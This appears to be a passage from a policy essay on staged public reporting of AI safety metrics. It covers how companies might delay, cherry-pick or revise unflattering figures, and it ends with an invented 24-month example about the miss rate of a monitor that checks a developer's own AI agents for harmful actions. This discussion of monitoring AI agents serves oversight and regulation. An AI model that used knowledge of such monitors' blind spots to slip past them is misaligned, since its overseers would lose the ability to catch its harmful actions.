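In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

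The individual indicators reveal more than the averages. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI, despite its high score, did not get the point for reporting limitations. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies mainly publish what helps them.

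But a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments, so they may have done more in private. The yes-or-no scoring also gives a thorough safety evaluation the same point as a thin one if both meet the minimum.

The scores involved a lot of judgement too. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before the whole team settled the rest. Since companies earned about half the points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The study also can't show how the companies would have behaved without the commitments. It gives a regulator reason to doubt that every company will voluntarily report unflattering metrics, but it can't show how much more they would report under a law.

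### Four ways a staged rule can fail

A developer can delay reporting forever by calling its metric immature. The signs of this are a reporting date that keeps moving, an explanation that never changes and no new attempt to fix the fault. The strongest sign is that the developer uses the figure for its own decisions, such as approving a release. A rule can limit the number of extensions and then give the test to someone else. It should also let a developer retire a metric that can't be made to work, if the developer explains why and proposes another way to answer the same question.

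A developer can also publish only its flattering metrics. Suppose it has six equally sound versions of its monitor test, the true miss rate is 24%, and each version's result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer runs all six and publishes the lowest result, it will report about 20% on average. The published result is real, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that there were five others. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Readers might suspect selective reporting if nearly every published metric improves, or if a metric in one system card is missing from the next. To prevent it, the rule should require developers to register each test with the regulator before running it and to report every result.

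When a developer launches a new version of a metric whenever results worsen, it is hard to tell whether it is acting in bad faith, because honest developers also look hardest for mistakes after a bad result. A regulator can instead count how many revisions raise the miss rate and how many lower it. If corrections were equally likely to do either, the chance of six in a row all lowering it would be 1 in 64. The EU AI Office's Code requires updated model reports to include a change log with the reasons for each update. A rule for metrics should also require the developer to test its latest model on both the old and new versions.

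Finally, a developer can send its figures to a regulator that can't assess them. The sign of this is that the regulator never questions a method or asks for more samples. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't require it to review the summaries of internal risk, which it must keep secure. The Institute for Progress writes that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with technical developments in automated AI research. It wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. A regulator could also hire outside evaluators. Each year it should publish how many reports it examined in detail and how many it could not assess, so that legislators can see whether the confidential stage is working.

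### Choices in designing the rule

The developer shouldn't decide alone when a metric is mature, because it has too much interest in the answer. A regulator may lack the skill, and an outside evaluator may depend on the developer for money and access. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose the conditions, the evaluator to decide whether the metric meets them, and the regulator to settle disputes. The Illinois General Assembly's Senate text is a useful model for protecting the evaluator's independence. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result.

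A rule can require the developer to publish something by a fixed date and use an evidence test to determine how precise it should be. Under the EU Code, companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A similar schedule would suit an immature metric, because the developer would have to decide again at each update whether the figure was ready.

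A developer that isn't ready to publish a figure should have to explain why. SB 53's rule on redactions is a good start because it requires developers to describe and justify what they remove and to keep the full text for five years. But a staged reporting rule should also cover results that never reached the document. The developer could list every metric it had calculated and say whether it withheld any of them as unreliable, dangerous or commercially sensitive, so that readers would at least know the withheld figures existed.

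Outside evaluators need access while the public waits for the figures. Otherwise a delay has no downside for the developer, and nobody can check whether its reasons are genuine. The developer should not be able to delay the evaluators' findings for long. The EU Code sets a similar limit for vulnerability reports. A signatory's disclosure policy can't let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

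Developers also need some protection if they publish early. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published a rate of 24%, disclosed all its doubts about the figure, and later found that the true rate was 35% would probably be safe under that law. The protection should not cover a developer that knew of a contrary result and left it out. The exemption applies only to this ban, so a developer might still worry that investors would sue it under other laws.

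The last choice is when a figure should start to have consequences. Penalising a bad provisional result would encourage developers to keep their metrics immature. Ignoring it would be worse if the result was a real warning. The EU Code suggests a middle way by requiring companies to add a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments. Suppose a developer forbids unattended agents if its monitor misses more than 40% of harmful actions. A measured miss rate of 30% would leave some room below that limit if the uncertainty range were 25% to 35%, but not if it were 15% to 45%. This gives the developer a reason to measure more precisely.

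This works only if having no result is at least as bad for a developer as having a poor one, since a developer that never tests its monitor has no range to report. The penalty for missing a deadline also has to be large enough to deter delay. According to the California State Assembly, changes to SB 53 cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer large enough to face the law's main duties, and delay could easily be worth more.

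### The danger of freezing young methods

Toner and colleagues raise two objections to strict disclosure laws. First, outdated requirements may be hard to change as understanding improves, which happened with California's count of disengagements in self-driving cars. Second, companies may become more guarded. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally, and a legal duty could give the companies' lawyers more control over what their colleagues share.

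Davies and Bearman's approach, which names the required information but leaves the method open, avoids most of the first problem. The EU Code already does this. It requires companies to report material changes that affect the risks, such as a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read, but it doesn't prescribe a legibility score. The regulator can put technical details in guidance that it updates more often than the rule.

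The rule should require a developer to keep using its registered test for a fixed period, so that it can't switch to whichever test makes its results look best. This brings back a little of the rigidity, but only for that developer's current test.

The objection about informal sharing is harder to answer, because no rule can make people candid. A short list of required information would leave more room for informal conversations than a long one. These conversations are useful alongside formal reporting, but they are a poor substitute for it because a company can stop them whenever it likes and the public learns little from them.

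### An illustrative rule over 24 months

The following rule covers one metric, the share of harmful actions by a developer's own agents that its monitor misses.

1. By month 1, the developer registers a test and the conditions for publishing a figure. It chooses the test, but an outside evaluator approved by the regulator must accept the conditions.
2. The evaluator and the regulator receive every result, including any that the developer discards.
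3. The developer publishes a description by month 3 and a provisional figure by month 9.
4. If the metric fails a condition, the developer publishes the evaluator's range and the reason for the failure by the same date. It then has six months to try again. After a second failure, the evaluator designs the test.
5. To change the test, the developer must give a reason and run its latest model on both versions.
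6. The developer pays no penalty for an honest figure that proves wrong, but it does for a missed date or a hidden result.
7. By month 24, the regulator either establishes the series or retires the metric and names a replacement. Until it establishes the series, results can tighten safeguards but not relax them.

Suppose this rule applies to a second invented developer, which would rather not publish anything. If the monitor's miss rate could plausibly be above 40%, the developer's safety policy requires a person's approval before agents delete files. The main condition for publishing is that the monitor's miss rates on the developer's actions and on the evaluator's actions differ by no more than 10 percentage points.

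| Month | What happens | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer registers 200 scenarios | The conditions and the dates |
| 3 | The monitor misses 32 of the 200 (16%) | "Fewer than one in five", on scenarios the developer wrote itself |
| 9 | The monitor misses 40 of 100 actions written by the evaluator, so the metric fails its advancement test | A range of 30% to 50%, the reason for the failure and a new date |
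| 11 | The developer drops 20 scenarios that it calls unrealistic, 14 of which the monitor had missed | The change and the reason for it |
| 15 | On 300 harder scenarios, the monitor misses 102 (34%), and it misses 37 of 100 new actions from the evaluator | A provisional figure of 34% (29% to 39%) |
| 24 | Three models in a row have been within the 10-point limit on the same test, with miss rates of 34%, 31% and 33% | An established series |

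The failure at month 9 delays the developer's own figure by six months, but the developer gains nothing from the delay. The public sees a range of 30% to 50%, which looks much worse than the 16% the developer had hoped to publish. Because the top of that range is above 40%, a person now has to approve deletions.

Dropping the 20 scenarios doesn't help the developer either. The miss rate on the remaining 180 falls to 10%, which is 30 points below the evaluator's result instead of 24. An easier test moves the developer further from passing, so the developer has to write harder scenarios.

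Passing at month 15 doesn't remove the approval requirement, because provisional figures can't be used to relax a safeguard. At month 24, the latest result is 33%, with a range of about 28% to 38%. Since the series is now established and the range is below 40%, the developer can ask to drop the requirement. That possibility gives even a reluctant developer a reason to finish the trial.

The rule still depends heavily on the actions the evaluator writes. If they are harder than anything a real agent would attempt, the public range will be unfairly high. If they are too easy, the metric will pass too soon. The regulator could have a second evaluator write half of the actions without seeing the first one's, and investigate if the monitor did much better on one half than the other.
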